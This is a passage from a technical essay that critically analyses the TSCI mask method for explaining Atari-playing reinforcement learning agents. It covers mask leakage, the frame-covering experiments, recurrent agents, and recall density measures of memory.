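where ⊙ again means multiplying pixel by pixel. SSINet produces one mask and applies it to all the frames in a stack. The TSCI model can give each frame different weights, so a car may be visible in the newest frame and hidden in the oldest.

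A mask with a weight of 1 everywhere would preserve every action and explain nothing. The loss therefore rewards hiding things:

L = Σₜ γᵗ [ d(π(f(Xₜ)), π(Xₜ)) + α |v(f(Xₜ)) − v(Xₜ)| ] − β Σₜ ‖1 − g(Xₜ)‖₁

The first part measures how much the mask changes the action and the critic v's value estimate. The last part sums 1 − g over all the pixels, which gives the total amount hidden. Since the number of pixels is fixed, rewarding this total is the same as penalizing each unit of mask weight by β, as SSINet does.

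Suppose β is 0.001. Hiding a ball of 10 pixels lowers the penalty on mask size by 0.01. If hiding it changes the action probabilities by a distance of 0.3, the mask keeps the ball. Hiding a score display of 100 pixels lowers the penalty by 0.1. If this changes the probabilities by only 0.05, the mask hides the display. So a dark area on a TSCI mask may still influence the action, but too little for its size. The extent of the mask depends on β as well as on the agent. When Shi and colleagues raised the corresponding coefficient for SSINet in Duckietown, the masks shrank towards the inner edges of the lane markings and the parts nearest the car.

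Intermediate weights are also hard to interpret. The driving agent brakes whenever the brightness of a red light is above 0.5. If the brightness is 0.9, the penalty pushes the weight down to about 0.56, which dims the light to just over 0.5 and keeps the agent braking. The weight shows how far we could dim the light while the agent keeps braking, not how strongly the braking depends on the light.

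Masking hides a pixel by turning it black, which has no effect on an object that is already black. SSINet had this problem in the Atari game Tennis, where a feature that the agent needed was black. The mask could give that feature a weight of zero without changing the image, so the feature would have seemed irrelevant. The researchers solved the problem by adding a little brightness to every pixel before masking. The TSCI model also hides pixels by multiplication, so an analyst who uses it should check for important black objects.

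### The network and its training

The mask comes from a U-Net, a type of network first developed to outline structures in medical images. An encoder compresses the image into a small grid of features, and a decoder expands this grid into a mask the size of the original image. Connections between the encoder and decoder carry fine detail across, which helps give the mask sharp edges.

Shi and colleagues build the encoder from the layers that the agent uses to extract features from its frames. They freeze these layers and train only the decoder, which reduces the risk of overfitting and means that the decoder works with the same features as the agent. The agent stays unchanged, but the method needs access to its internals. To adjust the decoder, the training procedure calculates, working backwards through the policy, how a small change in the mask would change the action.

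The researchers first let the agent play and record 10,000 episodes of 64 steps each, with the agent's inputs, actions and value estimates. This gives 640,000 stacks, compared with 50,000 single inputs for SSINet. For each recorded stack, the training procedure goes through four steps:

1. The encoder and decoder compute a mask from the complete stack.
2. The mask multiplies the stack, which darkens some of its pixels.
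3. The frozen policy and critic compute an action and a value from the darkened stack.
4. The loss compares these with the recorded action and value and adds the price of the mask, and the decoder's weights change slightly to reduce the total.

The agent never carries out the actions it would have chosen from the darkened stacks. The next stack always comes from the original recording. The loss therefore measures only direct effects, so training would not connect agent W's lane at the junction to the cue.

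### How temporal is the objective?

The definition of temporal causality links a set of features to a sequence of actions over a whole episode of 64 steps, but it does not specify which observation led to which action. To find that out, we have to look at the individual terms of the loss.

For a policy without a recurrent state, each term in the loss depends on a single stack. The distance at step 20, for example, involves only the stack at step 20, its mask, and the policy's output with and without that mask. We could therefore cut all 10,000 episodes into separate steps and shuffle them without changing the total loss for any decoder, as long as each step kept its discount weight. Shi and colleagues present it as an important difference that their objective treats an episode as one sample, while CXPlain's uses independent pairs of inputs and actions. For this kind of agent, the objectives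 themselves differ only in the weight of each step.

The TSCI model represents time mainly through the stack of four frames. Each frame has its own mask, so the model can show that the present action depends on where a car was one, two or three steps ago. Like a saliency map of stacked frames, it cannot show the influence of earlier steps.

It's hard to see what the discount weights contribute. With a discount of 0.99, a change to the action at step 63 has a weight of only 0.53 in the loss, but there is no obvious reason why an explanation of that action should be less faithful than an explanation of the action at step 0.

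The penalty on the mask is not discounted over time, but the change in the action is. For the decoder, a change in the action counts in full at step 0, against a penalty of β for each unit of mask. At step 63, the change counts for only 0.53 times as much against the same penalty, which is equivalent to raising β by 88 percent. The masks may therefore become sparser towards the end of an episode even if the agent relies on just as much of the picture, and a viewer could easily mistake this for a change in the agent's attention.

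The strength of this effect depends on whether the decoder can infer the time step from the stack, since the step number is not part of its input. If similar images appear throughout the 64 steps, the decoder can only learn an average. The average weight is 0.74, so the discount then has the same effect as a penalty about 35 percent higher at every step. But if the score or the number of remaining bricks indicates how much time has passed, the decoder can learn to hide more in the later steps. We could check this by training a second decoder without the discount and comparing the two decoders' masks.

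### Agents with a recurrent state

With a recurrent agent, the policy's output at step 10 also depends on its recurrent state, so the loss may no longer split into separate steps. Whether it still splits depends on whether the earlier stacks were masked when the network computed that state.

If the mask covered only the present stack and the recurrent state came from the original frames, no mask would include the cue that determines agent M's turn. When M sees the cue, it stores one bit and keeps walking down the middle lane, as it would after the other cue. Hiding the cue at that step doesn't change the action, so the mask leaves it out. At the junction, the cue is no longer in view, and the stored bit is intact. The masks may also be too sparse, since the recurrent state can make up for what they hide, as it could when Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the newest frame.

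If the recurrent state comes from the masked frames instead, hiding the cue at step 0 leaves M with nothing to store, and its turn at step 10 is likely to change. The loss includes that change with a weight of 0.90. To avoid this penalty, the decoder has to keep the cue visible at step 0, although the cue has no effect on the action at that step. The objective is then temporal in a much stronger sense, because an effect ten steps later determines what the mask shows at step 0.

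The researchers do not specify in the paper's main text which of these procedures they used. In their formulas, the policy depends only on the present stack, which fits the first procedure. Their emphasis on whole episodes would make more sense with the second. This detail matters more than the derivation from Granger for anyone who wants to use the method to find old causes.

Even the second procedure would have limits. The mask at step 0 would show that the cue affects the agent's actions, but not which ones. To find that out, an analyst would have to hide the cue and see which later terms in the loss increase. The decoder also has no memory, which Shi and colleagues considered unnecessary because the input already contains several frames. But suppose a sign at the entrance determines whether the agent should obey or ignore the arrows further on. Once the sign has left those frames, the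 decoder receives the same input in both cases and has to produce the same mask, although the arrows matter only when the agent should obey them.

### What the shape of a mask can give away

The decoder computes its mask from the complete stack, including the parts it then hides, so the mask itself can carry information about those parts.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with L2X, a method that trains two networks together. One network selects pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, and the other predicts the digit from those pixels alone. The pair achieved 96 percent accuracy even when the first network could select only one pixel, which doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit that reliably. The first network had identified the digit itself and encoded it in the pixel's position, which the second network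 had learned to decode.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the task is to add them.

| First input | Second input | What the mask shows | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first input is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second input is 1 | 1 |
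| 1 | 0 | second input is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The masks hide 62.5 percent of the inputs, but someone who knows the rule behind them can always give the correct sum. In the first row, the mask shows only that the first input is 1, and from that value alone the sum could be 1 or 2. The person can tell which it is by using the rule to work out why the mask shows the first input.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a method avoids such leaks only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it shows. Changing something the mask hides must not change the mask. Their own method meets this condition by revealing inputs one at a time and choosing each new one based only on those already visible. The TSCI model does not meet it because the decoder starts from the whole picture.

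The masks can fail this condition without being misleading. In L2X, the second network learned the code because the two networks trained together. The TSCI model's policy is frozen, so it can't learn what a particular mask shape might mean. Freezing the policy also gives some protection against another failure that Jethani and colleagues describe, in which the explanation leaves out an input that determines which other inputs matter. Suppose a traffic light determines whether a driver must watch the left or the right lane. A network trained with the masks could infer the light's colour from the lane that the mask shows, whereas a frozen policy usually needs the light itself as input.

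However, the decoder can still adapt to the policy. It receives the features from which the agent computes its action, and these are enough to determine the action if the agent has no recurrent state. The decoder can then produce any pattern of light and dark that makes the frozen policy choose that action. Suppose an agent turns towards the brighter half of the picture, and a lamp makes the left half brighter. If part of the left wall is as bright as the lamp, a mask of the same size that shows only a patch of this wall produces the same turn, but it highlights the wall instead of the lamp that made the left half brighter.

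Jethani and colleagues associate methods that keep the original model, including CXPlain, with unfamiliar inputs instead. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) also treats unfamiliar inputs and encoded predictions as separate problems. The two problems are connected in the TSCI model, where the decoder can steer the policy with a patch of wall because the policy was never trained on isolated patches on a black background.

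Leaks become more serious when someone tests masks by training a new network on masked images. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use the example of pictures with an object on either the left or the right. If we black out the object, a new network can still learn which side it was on from the position of the black area. Rong and colleagues divide the information that such a network can use into three parts:

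I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here x′ is the altered picture, C is the correct answer, M is the mask, and I measures shared information. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the answer once we know the mask, and the second is the information the mask's shape gives. The third corrects for the part of the mask's information that we cannot recover from the altered picture. In the example, the remaining pixels give no information and the shape gives 1 bit. The black area makes the mask completely visible, so the correction is zero and the new network has the full 1 bit. To remedy this, Rong and colleagues fill the gaps with values that resemble the surrounding pixels, which makes the mask harder to detect.

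Researchers have also tried to detect leaks after the fact. Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains an evaluating network on inputs with random parts hidden, so the shape of a mask carries no information during training. If the network does badly on a method's masks, those masks probably relied on a code, but a good result does not prove that there is none. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews designed to encode the predicted answer in the choice of words. With only 10 words visible, the evaluating network's accuracy was 83.7 percent, too high to expose the code. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove that EVAL-X and two other common scores do not reliably rank explanations without a code above those with one, and they propose a score that does.

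We can test a mask for an agent by filling the hidden areas with pixels from other recorded moments instead of making them black. If the visible part is enough to determine the action, the action should stay the same whatever the hidden areas contain. In the example of the lamp and the wall, a mask that shows only the patch of wall would fail, because some of the replacement frames would have a lamp on the right, and the agent would then turn right or hesitate between the two sides.

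## What did the experiments with the TSCI model show?

Shi and colleagues tested the TSCI model mainly on agents that play Atari games. In Enduro, the masks left small areas visible, such as the cars ahead, and darkened most of the rest. A car was bright in the two newest frames of the stack and dimmer in the two oldest. The researchers concluded that the agent uses a car's position in several frames, which together show its speed and direction, and that older positions matter less. They warned that brightness shows only relative importance and depends on β, the penalty on the mask, so the dim frames may still matter.

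The masks looked sharper than maps made by SARFA, blurring and gradients. The researchers judged that the other maps highlighted irrelevant objects or missed relevant ones. But this judgment assumes that a person can tell which objects are relevant to the agent, and the researchers had objected to that standard in Atrey and colleagues' work.

The researchers also compared the masks of two agents trained with different algorithms, PPO and A2C. The masks were similar, but the PPO agent's were brighter and more complete, which the researchers suggested partly explains why PPO usually scores higher. One visual comparison is weak evidence for this, because an agent that plays better may well produce clearer masks, whatever the reason it plays better.

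### New policies trained on the selected pixels

To compare the methods numerically, the researchers trained new policies that each received only the pixels one method had selected. If those pixels contain the information needed to play, the new policy should score well. Shi and colleagues ran this test for SSINet in 2020. In 2023, Yang and colleagues published the same kind of score for masks that preserve the agent's reward instead of its action. The table combines the results, each an average of five runs.

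| Method that selected the pixels | Enduro | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| TSCI | 2903 | 2517 |
| Reward-preserving masks | 2802 | 2561 |
| SSINet | 2755 | 2357 |
| SARFA | 2369 | 2085 |
| Blurring | 1741 | 1830 |
| Gradients | 819 | 836 |

TSCI's score is 23 percent higher than SARFA's in Enduro and 21 percent higher in Seaquest. It is more than three times the gradient method's score in Enduro and almost exactly three times in Seaquest. Its lead over SSINet is much smaller, at 5 percent in Enduro and 7 percent in Seaquest, and the 2021 paper's table does not include SSINet. But SSINet is the most informative comparison because it uses one mask for all four frames and trains on separate steps. The gap between the two scores is therefore the best available estimate of what TSCI's treatment of time adds.

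We can't tell whether that gap is real, because none of the three papers reports how much the scores varied between runs. If they typically varied by 10 percent, the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages would be about 6 percent, roughly the size of TSCI's lead over SSINet. The lead over SARFA would still be convincing.

The blurring and gradient scores are the same in all three papers, so those in the later papers apparently come from the 2020 paper. The 2020 paper describes agents without a recurrent layer, while the TSCI agents have one, so the scores may not all come from the same kind of policy. The tables also lack a score for policies trained on complete frames, which would show how much lower the scores are with even the best masks.

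Even a large lead would be weak evidence of which pixels the original agent used, because the new policies can learn to rely on other pixels or on the shape of the mask.

### Is a saliency map a fair opponent?

The saliency methods score each part of a frame separately and aren't designed to find a set of pixels that is sufficient on its own. Multiplying a frame by a saliency map may therefore produce an image that the agent cannot use, even if the map ranks the pixels well.

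Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, tested their own learned mask, VisionMask, without retraining the agents. They showed each agent the masked picture and checked whether it chose the same action as before. With VisionMask, it did so 98.7 percent of the time in Enduro and 99.6 percent in Seaquest. With SARFA's maps, it did so 27.9 and 44.8 percent of the time, and blurring gave almost the same results as SARFA.

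The saliency maps did better in another test than these figures suggest. Zuo and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the probability of the chosen action fell. They scored each method by the area under the curve, where lower is better. In Enduro, VisionMask scored 32.9, SARFA 33.3 and blurring 34.6, so SARFA was almost as good as VisionMask at finding pixels whose removal changes the action. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, starting with an empty picture and adding the most important pixels first. Higher scores were better in this version, and VisionMask led by 41.2 to 33.4 in Enduro and by 34.3 to 8.7 in Seaquest.

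Learned masks are clearly better at finding pixels that are enough to produce the action, which is what they are trained to do. The TSCI paper's retraining test also rewards sufficiency, so it favours the TSCI model and is easier for it than a deletion test would have been.

How much of the image a mask leaves visible also matters. RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image, preserved the agent's action 90.3 percent of the time in Enduro, but its maps included almost every pixel. The main text of the TSCI paper does not report how much of the image each method showed to the new policies.

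### The original agent on masked frames

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues kept the original agent and compared three objectives for training the mask network. The first was the TSCI objective. The second, which they named after CXPlain, matched the agent's output at separate steps. They adapted it from CXPlain by replacing the unknown optimal action, using the same triangle inequality as in their own derivation. The third was an imitation objective, which rewarded a mask when the masked agent gave a high probability to the original agent's action. All three also matched the critic's value estimate and used the same network.

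The researchers started two runs of the game from the same state. In one, the agent saw complete frames. In the other, it saw only what the mask left visible, and its actions determined what happened next. This is a removal test over a whole episode, and it includes effects through the world, which the training loss leaves out. The comparison used four measures:

- **Temporal causality error** is the part of the TSCI loss that measures changes in the agent's action and value estimate, without the discount.
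- **Normalised return** is the masked agent's total reward divided by the original agent's total reward.
- **Action mismatch** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities in the two runs at the same step.
- **State mismatch** is the squared difference between the critic's value estimates in the two runs at the same step.

On average over seven episodes, all three objectives kept the agent's full return. TSCI had the lowest temporal causality error and the smallest mismatches in actions and states. The researchers took this as evidence that their objective explains long-term behaviour more reliably.

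The full return is useful because it shows that the agent can play well from the visible pixels alone, without retraining. The normalised return was 1 or higher. Similarly, in Duckietown, Shi and colleagues' agent scored higher with SSINet's masks than without them on nine of ten maps. But a mask that improves the agent's score has changed the agent's behaviour, which these masks were meant to preserve.

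A lower temporal causality error is weak evidence for TSCI, because TSCI's training minimises nearly the same quantity. Comparing the methods on action mismatch also puts the imitation objective at a disadvantage. If the original agent gives "up" a probability of 0.6 and then moves up, a mask that raises this probability to 0.95 cuts the imitation loss from 0.51 to 0.05, even though the mask moves the agent further from its original probabilities.

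TSCI's advantage over the CXPlain objective is harder to explain. The temporal causality error gives every step equal weight, as the single-step CXPlain objective does. TSCI's training gives later steps less weight, so we would expect TSCI to do slightly worse on this measure, if anything. Perhaps training on whole episodes helped because the agents have a recurrent state. But TSCI may have left more of each picture visible, which would tend to reduce all the mismatches. To rule this out, we would have to compare masks of equal size.

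The mismatches between runs are also less direct than their names suggest. If the masked agent overtakes a car two steps late, the traffic in the two runs soon differs, and from then on the measure compares decisions made in different situations. A single early error can therefore dominate the result, and seven episodes is a small sample for averaging out such errors. State mismatch compares the values the critic gives to states rather than the states themselves, so two quite different positions on the road count as a perfect match if their values are the same.

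### Hiding frames one at a time

The researchers next tested how much the agent depends on each frame in its stack. They blacked out part of the scene in selected frames, let the unchanged agent play and measured its average return. They numbered the frames from 1 (the oldest) to 4 (the current one), so "34" means they blacked out part of the two newest frames.

| Frames covered | Effect on the agent's return |
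|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | no obvious loss |
| 4 alone | larger loss |
| 34 | clear loss |
| 123 | loss, but no collapse |
| 234 | near collapse |
| 1234 | near collapse |

Shi and colleagues concluded that earlier frames matter less than the current one, but that the agent also needs the "temporal dependence" between frames. This term refers to the information about movement that several frames give together.

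The agent may use an earlier frame even though hiding it has only a small effect. Two clear frames are enough to estimate a car's speed, and the agent still has three after losing one, so the hidden frame may be redundant, like one of agent R's two cues.

The researchers' own masks support this interpretation. They kept the same agent but trained a new TSCI model for each way of covering the frames. When they covered frame 3 or frame 4, the masks became brighter in the earlier frames. So a frame that looks unimportant in the ordinary masks can serve as a backup, and those masks alone would not have revealed this redundancy in the agent.

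The agent's near collapse with all four frames covered is weaker evidence that it depends on links between frames. It never sees the covered part of the scene, so it would crash into hidden cars even if it had no use for their speed. The scheme "123" tests the need for earlier frames more directly because it leaves the current frame intact, and the agent did not collapse under it.

Even this test leaves the agent some information about the past. Each video frame enters the stack at position 4, then moves to positions 3, 2 and 1 over the next three steps. If we cover only the first three positions, the agent still sees every frame once, when it is new, and can store what it needs in its recurrent state. Under "234", it also sees every frame once, but three steps late. The large difference between the two schemes may therefore come mostly from the delay. To hide one observation from a recurrent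 agent, we would have to cover it in all four stacks that contain it and leave the other observations visible.

Covering a frame may also mislead the agent. If a car is visible in frames 1 to 3 but missing from frame 4, it seems to have suddenly vanished, and the agent may drive into the space. The researchers argue that the loss of background cannot explain the lower returns, because the agent played well when TSCI's masks removed the background. That is a sensible control for missing background, but the masks kept the important objects visible, so it doesn't test the effect of objects disappearing for one frame.

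### Recurrent agents and single frames

In principle, a recurrent agent should not need a stack of frames. Shi and colleagues tested this by training five kinds of agent, five times each. One kind had no recurrent layer. The other four were recurrent and received one, two, three or four frames at each step.

The recurrent agent did badly with single frames. Scores improved as the stack grew, but agents with two or three frames still did worse than the agent with four. The agent without a recurrent layer did not do much worse than the recurrent agent with four frames. The researchers concluded that image-based agents generally need frame stacking even if they have a recurrent layer.

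The researchers then used TSCI masks to look for the reason. For the agent with single frames, the masks were bright in the current frame and almost dark in the earlier ones. In one example, the mask was brighter on the background of the current frame than on the lane lines in earlier frames. They concluded that the agent fails to use earlier frames through its recurrent state.

The masks cannot easily support that conclusion, because the mask network computes each mask from the current input alone. When the input is a single frame, the network masks that frame when it is new, and the mask can't darken as the frame ages. A row of such masks therefore shows what mattered in each frame when it arrived, not how much the latest action depends on frames from several steps ago. Measuring that dependence would require changing an old frame and rerunning the agent's network.

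The lower scores don't depend on this interpretation, and the researchers suggest two explanations for them. The recurrent layer may lose information, which could hurt an agent that relies on small differences between frames more than it would hurt a program that processes text. Training may also provide too little guidance about what to store. The network has to learn to recognise objects and work out which earlier events led to a reward, and rewards are often rare. In Pong, for example, Yang and colleagues counted about 22 steps with a nonzero reward in an average episode of 1,634 steps. The TSCI researchers mention that extra training tasks that teach a network to summarise each frame might help, but they leave testing these explanations to future work.

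Other Atari results contradict the general claim that rare rewards alone prevent a recurrent network from learning about movement. Hausknecht and Stone's recurrent agent learned to play Pong from single frames, and the recurrent agents of Greydanus and colleagues also played well with one frame per step. Pong's rewards are rare for these agents too. The TSCI agents' failure may instead be due to their games, their training algorithm or the details of their recurrent layer.

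*Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) describes agents that combine information over time using attention, a mechanism that gives different weights to different parts of the input. The agents performed well on Atari games, but their attention to past frames probably missed key events, so an agent can evidently score well without its attention giving a clear picture of its memory. The paper proposes checking the model in a much simpler artificial environment.

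### Why do the oldest frames look unimportant?

In the masks of an agent with four frames, the two oldest frames are dim, and covering either one hardly affects the score. Yet agents trained with only two frames do worse than agents trained with four. Both findings can be true because the first concerns an agent already trained with four frames, and doesn't show how well an agent would do if trained with only two.

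The masks are used to find a small part of a trained policy's input that is enough to reproduce its actions. If the newest two frames usually show how a car is moving, the mask can usually leave out the others. Training a new agent with fewer frames is closer to a Granger test, because the agent can adapt to the input it receives. A lower score means that the missing frames contained useful information that the agent could not replace, even with a recurrent state.

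The older frames may also matter only occasionally. Two frames may be enough on an open road but not when one car briefly hides another. An average over thousands of ordinary moments would make the oldest frames look dim, even if the score depends on a few difficult moments. Or the extra frames may help the agent learn a good policy, even if the finished policy rarely uses them. Dim pixels can also carry information, since the network may still easily detect a car at a fifth of its normal brightness against a black background.

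Covering frames 1 and 2 together in a trained four-frame agent would help narrow this down. If its score stayed the same, the extra frames would probably have helped mainly during training. The paper discusses covering each of these frames alone, and covering them along with frame 3, but not covering only frames 1 and 2 together. Until someone runs this test, an older frame appearing dim in a TSCI mask is poor evidence that the observation had no influence.

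The experiments also cover only a short time. In many Atari studies, the agent chooses an action only once every four screen frames. If the TSCI agents did the same, their four-frame stack covers about a fifth of a second, and a 64-step training episode lasts just over four seconds. The researchers call their explanations "long-term" because they compare the agent's behaviour over an episode, but no test identifies an influence from an observation outside the stack.

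### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the TSCI results. The closest follow-up is by Yang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the TSCI team. They describe TSCI as a successor to SSINet that also accounts for time, but they used SSINet in their experiments.

Their main criticism, that masks which preserve actions include details irrelevant to reward, probably applies to TSCI as well, because TSCI also aims to preserve actions. To find out why SSINet's masks highlighted the yellow line in Duckietown, the researchers trained another mask network by reinforcement learning and rewarded it for preserving actions. It highlighted the yellow line too, so the cause was the goal of preserving actions and not the way the network learned.

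The yellow line also shows that it is risky to judge a mask by what people expect. In 2020, Shi and colleagues marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line as the "true" features of the road, partly because human drivers use them. They then trained SSINet with different penalties on the mask. Returns tended to be higher when the mask covered more of these lines and less of the background, and a score combining the two explained between 50 and 76 percent of the variation in return, depending on the map. But this was a correlation, and the later experiment suggests that the yellow centre line contributed little to the agent's success.

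VisionMask, which Zuo and colleagues did not compare with TSCI, addresses a weakness in both earlier mask networks. Its training checks both the visible and hidden parts of the picture. If the agent sees only the hidden part, it should be equally likely to choose any action. For agent R, a mask that shows only one cue would fail this check, because R could still use the hidden cue to decide where to turn. The mask would have to show both cues, unless the penalty on its size were too high.

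The same researchers also used VisionMask to test two design choices that TSCI makes. In Super Mario Bros., they filled hidden areas with either a background colour or black, which is what TSCI's multiplication produces. On the test that adds important pixels to an empty picture, VisionMask scored 67.5 with the background colour and 51.7 with black. Replacing its mask network with a U-Net, which TSCI uses, lowered the score from 67.5 to 56.8. Switching TSCI to a background colour and VisionMask's mask network would be easy to try, though TSCI has a different loss and might not improve by the same amount.

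*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a category for methods that explain sequences of behaviour. Its table lists 13 works, and TSCI is not among them. Six of the works compare what the agent did with an alternative sequence of actions, such as one proposed by a user. Another four look for the elements of an episode that most affected whether the agent reached a goal.

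## How can the influence of the past be measured in agents with long memories?

A recurrent agent's current action may depend on any frame since the start of the episode. For each possible action, one backward pass through the recurrent state gives a gradient for every pixel in these frames. Wang and colleagues, who designed the POPGym Arcade games, based a measure of memory on these gradients. They tested it on games where they knew which frames should matter.

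### Recall density

Suppose the agent is at step n and has a Q-value, or expected long-run reward, for each action a. For each observation oₜ so far, we calculate how fast the Q-values change with each pixel and add up the absolute values:

gₜ = Σₐ ‖∂Qₙ(a) / ∂oₜ‖₁

The recall density of the observation is its share of the total:

δ(t) = gₜ / (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ)

For example, with three observations and two actions, the sums over all pixels might be:

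| Observation | Gradient for "left" | Gradient for "right" | gₜ | Recall density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o₀ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| o₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| o₂ (present) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Earlier frames then account for 40 percent of the agent's sensitivity at step 2. Another version of the measure uses action probabilities instead of Q-values.

Wang and colleagues average the density over many episodes, so the result doesn't depend on a few striking examples. Because episodes differ in length, they rescale time so that 0 is the first frame and 1 is the present one. This rescaling works well for a cue that always comes first. But a frame from three steps ago is at 0.7 when the present step is 10 and at 0.97 when it is 100, so the average obscures any habit of looking back a fixed number of steps.

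The shares can also exaggerate the importance of the past. If the present frame has a gradient 100 times as large as that of each of the 99 frames before it, no single old frame matters much, but together they receive about half of the recall density.

The opposite error is also possible, because a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose agent M represents the cue as c = 1 for left and c = −1 for right, and stores tanh(5c), which is very close to 1 or −1. Swapping the cue changes the stored number by about 2 and flips the turn. But the slope of tanh(5c) at either cue value is only about 0.0009. If the turn depends directly on the stored number and the present frame has a gradient of 0.5, the cue's recall density is only about 0.2 percent. Recall density can therefore be close to zero even for a cue that the agent stores very reliably.

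Integrated gradients reduce this problem. This method averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*). The average slope of M's stored number between c = 0 and c = 1 is almost exactly 1, so the cue gets a high score.

### Games with a known right answer

Each of the ten POPGym Arcade games has a fully observable and a partially observable version. The two versions have the same rules, image size and actions, and differ only in what the screen shows. In the full version of Minesweeper, for instance, the agent sees all the numbers uncovered so far, while in the partial version it only gets information about its current cell.

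In a fully observable game, the present frame contains everything that matters for the future, so a perfect value function would ignore older frames and their recall density would be zero. Most explanation studies have no such standard, so researchers often have to judge by eye whether a map highlights the right things. But the standard only describes what the agent ought to use. If old frames receive a high recall density, either the agent actually depends on them or the gradients are misleading.

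The paired games also help to separate memory from other influences on an agent's score. The observability gap is the score that an agent with memory loses when it plays the partial version instead of the full one. The memory bias is the difference that adding memory makes in the full version, where memory shouldn't be needed. The easiest version of Breakout gives these average scores for an agent without memory and for two agents with different recurrent layers:

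| Agent | Full version | Partial version | Observability gap | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.86 | −0.01 | | |
| Linear recurrent unit (LRU) | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| MinGRU | 0.75 | −0.27 | 1.02 | −0.11 |

The LRU and MinGRU both slightly reduce the score when the agent can see everything. When the ball sometimes disappears, the LRU raises the score a great deal, while MinGRU does worse than no memory. Across all the games, the memory bias is negative for every kind of memory.

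Similar scores can hide such differences. Averaged over all the partial versions, MinGRU scored 0.471 and another memory, the gated delta network, scored 0.469. The gated delta network was better at reconstructing what the screen didn't show, with an observability gap 0.090 smaller, but its memory bias was 0.091 more negative, which almost exactly cancelled out this advantage.

### Weight on irrelevant frames

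Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory, including recurrent layers and a transformer, a network that looks back directly at stored past inputs. In the fully observable games, recall density was spread over the whole episode, when it should have been entirely on the present frame. Frames from the first two thirds had a considerable share, and some of them showed an empty board with no useful information. The researchers call this spread "value smearing". It occurred even though the agents could have bypassed their memory through a direct connection from the present frame to the policy.

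Old frames could help to predict reward even if the screen shows the whole game, because an agent's later actions may depend on its memory and affect how much reward it earns. But this cannot account for all of the smearing of gradients over past frames. In one experiment, researchers trained agents whose Q-values predicted only the immediate reward, a prediction that older frames cannot improve once the present frame and action are known. In a pole-balancing game, the gradients still spread over the past.

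The smearing also appeared with two other training algorithms. A change in Q-values need not affect behaviour, but one of these algorithms learns action probabilities directly, and a change in those does affect it.

To test whether old frames influence decisions, Wang and colleagues altered recorded episodes and fed them to the agents again. They subtracted the average Q-value from each action's Q-value, so that only changes in the actions' relative values would count. Adding noise to a single frame sometimes changed the agent's preferred action much later. In the pole-balancing game, an agent with an LRU could still choose differently 50 or 100 steps after the noisy frame.

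Because the noise might have disrupted the image-processing layers rather than the memory, the researchers also shuffled the first few observations of an episode without changing the frames. This again disturbed later decisions, including those of a transformer, so the effect is not limited to recurrent states.

These are removal tests, and they measure direct effects because the later observations stay as recorded. They show that old frames can change the agent's decisions, so the smearing is not just an artefact of gradients. But the tests use unfamiliar inputs. For example, a shuffled recording of a moving pole shows it jumping between positions, which never happens in the game. The tests are good evidence that one strange moment can disturb an agent for a long time, but weaker evidence of how much ordinary old frames influence it.

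Wang and colleagues suggest that smearing may be one reason memory lowers scores in fully observable games, but say this needs further study.

### A memory that nobody trained

An agent can remember an observation without having learned to store it. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave agents recurrent units with fixed random weights and trained only the surrounding layers, which prepare the input or turn the memory's contents into actions.

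In a memory task much like M's corridor, the agent sees one bit, waits through blank observations, and then has to report the bit. The trained LRU succeeded every time with delays of up to 512 steps, and the frozen one with delays of up to 256. For the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which uses learned gates to control what it keeps, the limit was 128 steps whether or not it was frozen.

Frozen memories also did well on harder tasks:

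| Tasks | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot control, 7 settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| POPGym Arcade, 4 games | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

On 18 simpler memory tasks without images, the frozen LRU scored 0.464 and the trained one 0.458. Also freezing the layers after the recurrent units lowered the frozen LRU's score to 0.392, so learning how to use the memory helped even when the agent couldn't learn what to store.

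The LRU's equation shows why a random memory can work:

hₜ = Λhₜ₋₁ + Boₜ

Here h is the recurrent state, o is the input, B is a fixed set of weights, and Λ multiplies each number in the state by a fixed factor λ at every step. An observation from k steps ago is still in the state, multiplied by λᵏ. If λ has magnitude 0.99, about 8 percent of the observation's original contribution remains after 256 steps, and if it is 0.999, about 77 percent does. The layers after the memory learn which of these remaining contributions to use.

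A classifier trained to read an old cue from an agent's recurrent state can succeed even if the agent's memory is random and the agent never uses the cue. Its success shows only that the agent could use the information. To show that the agent does use it, we have to change the information in the recurrent state and see whether the action changes.

The result also casts doubt on the idea that the TSCI team's recurrent agents scored poorly with single frames because training gives too little guidance about what to store. An untrained memory can be enough for some tasks, though not for all. Wang, He and Jin cite earlier agents with frozen recurrent networks that failed at tasks such as counting.

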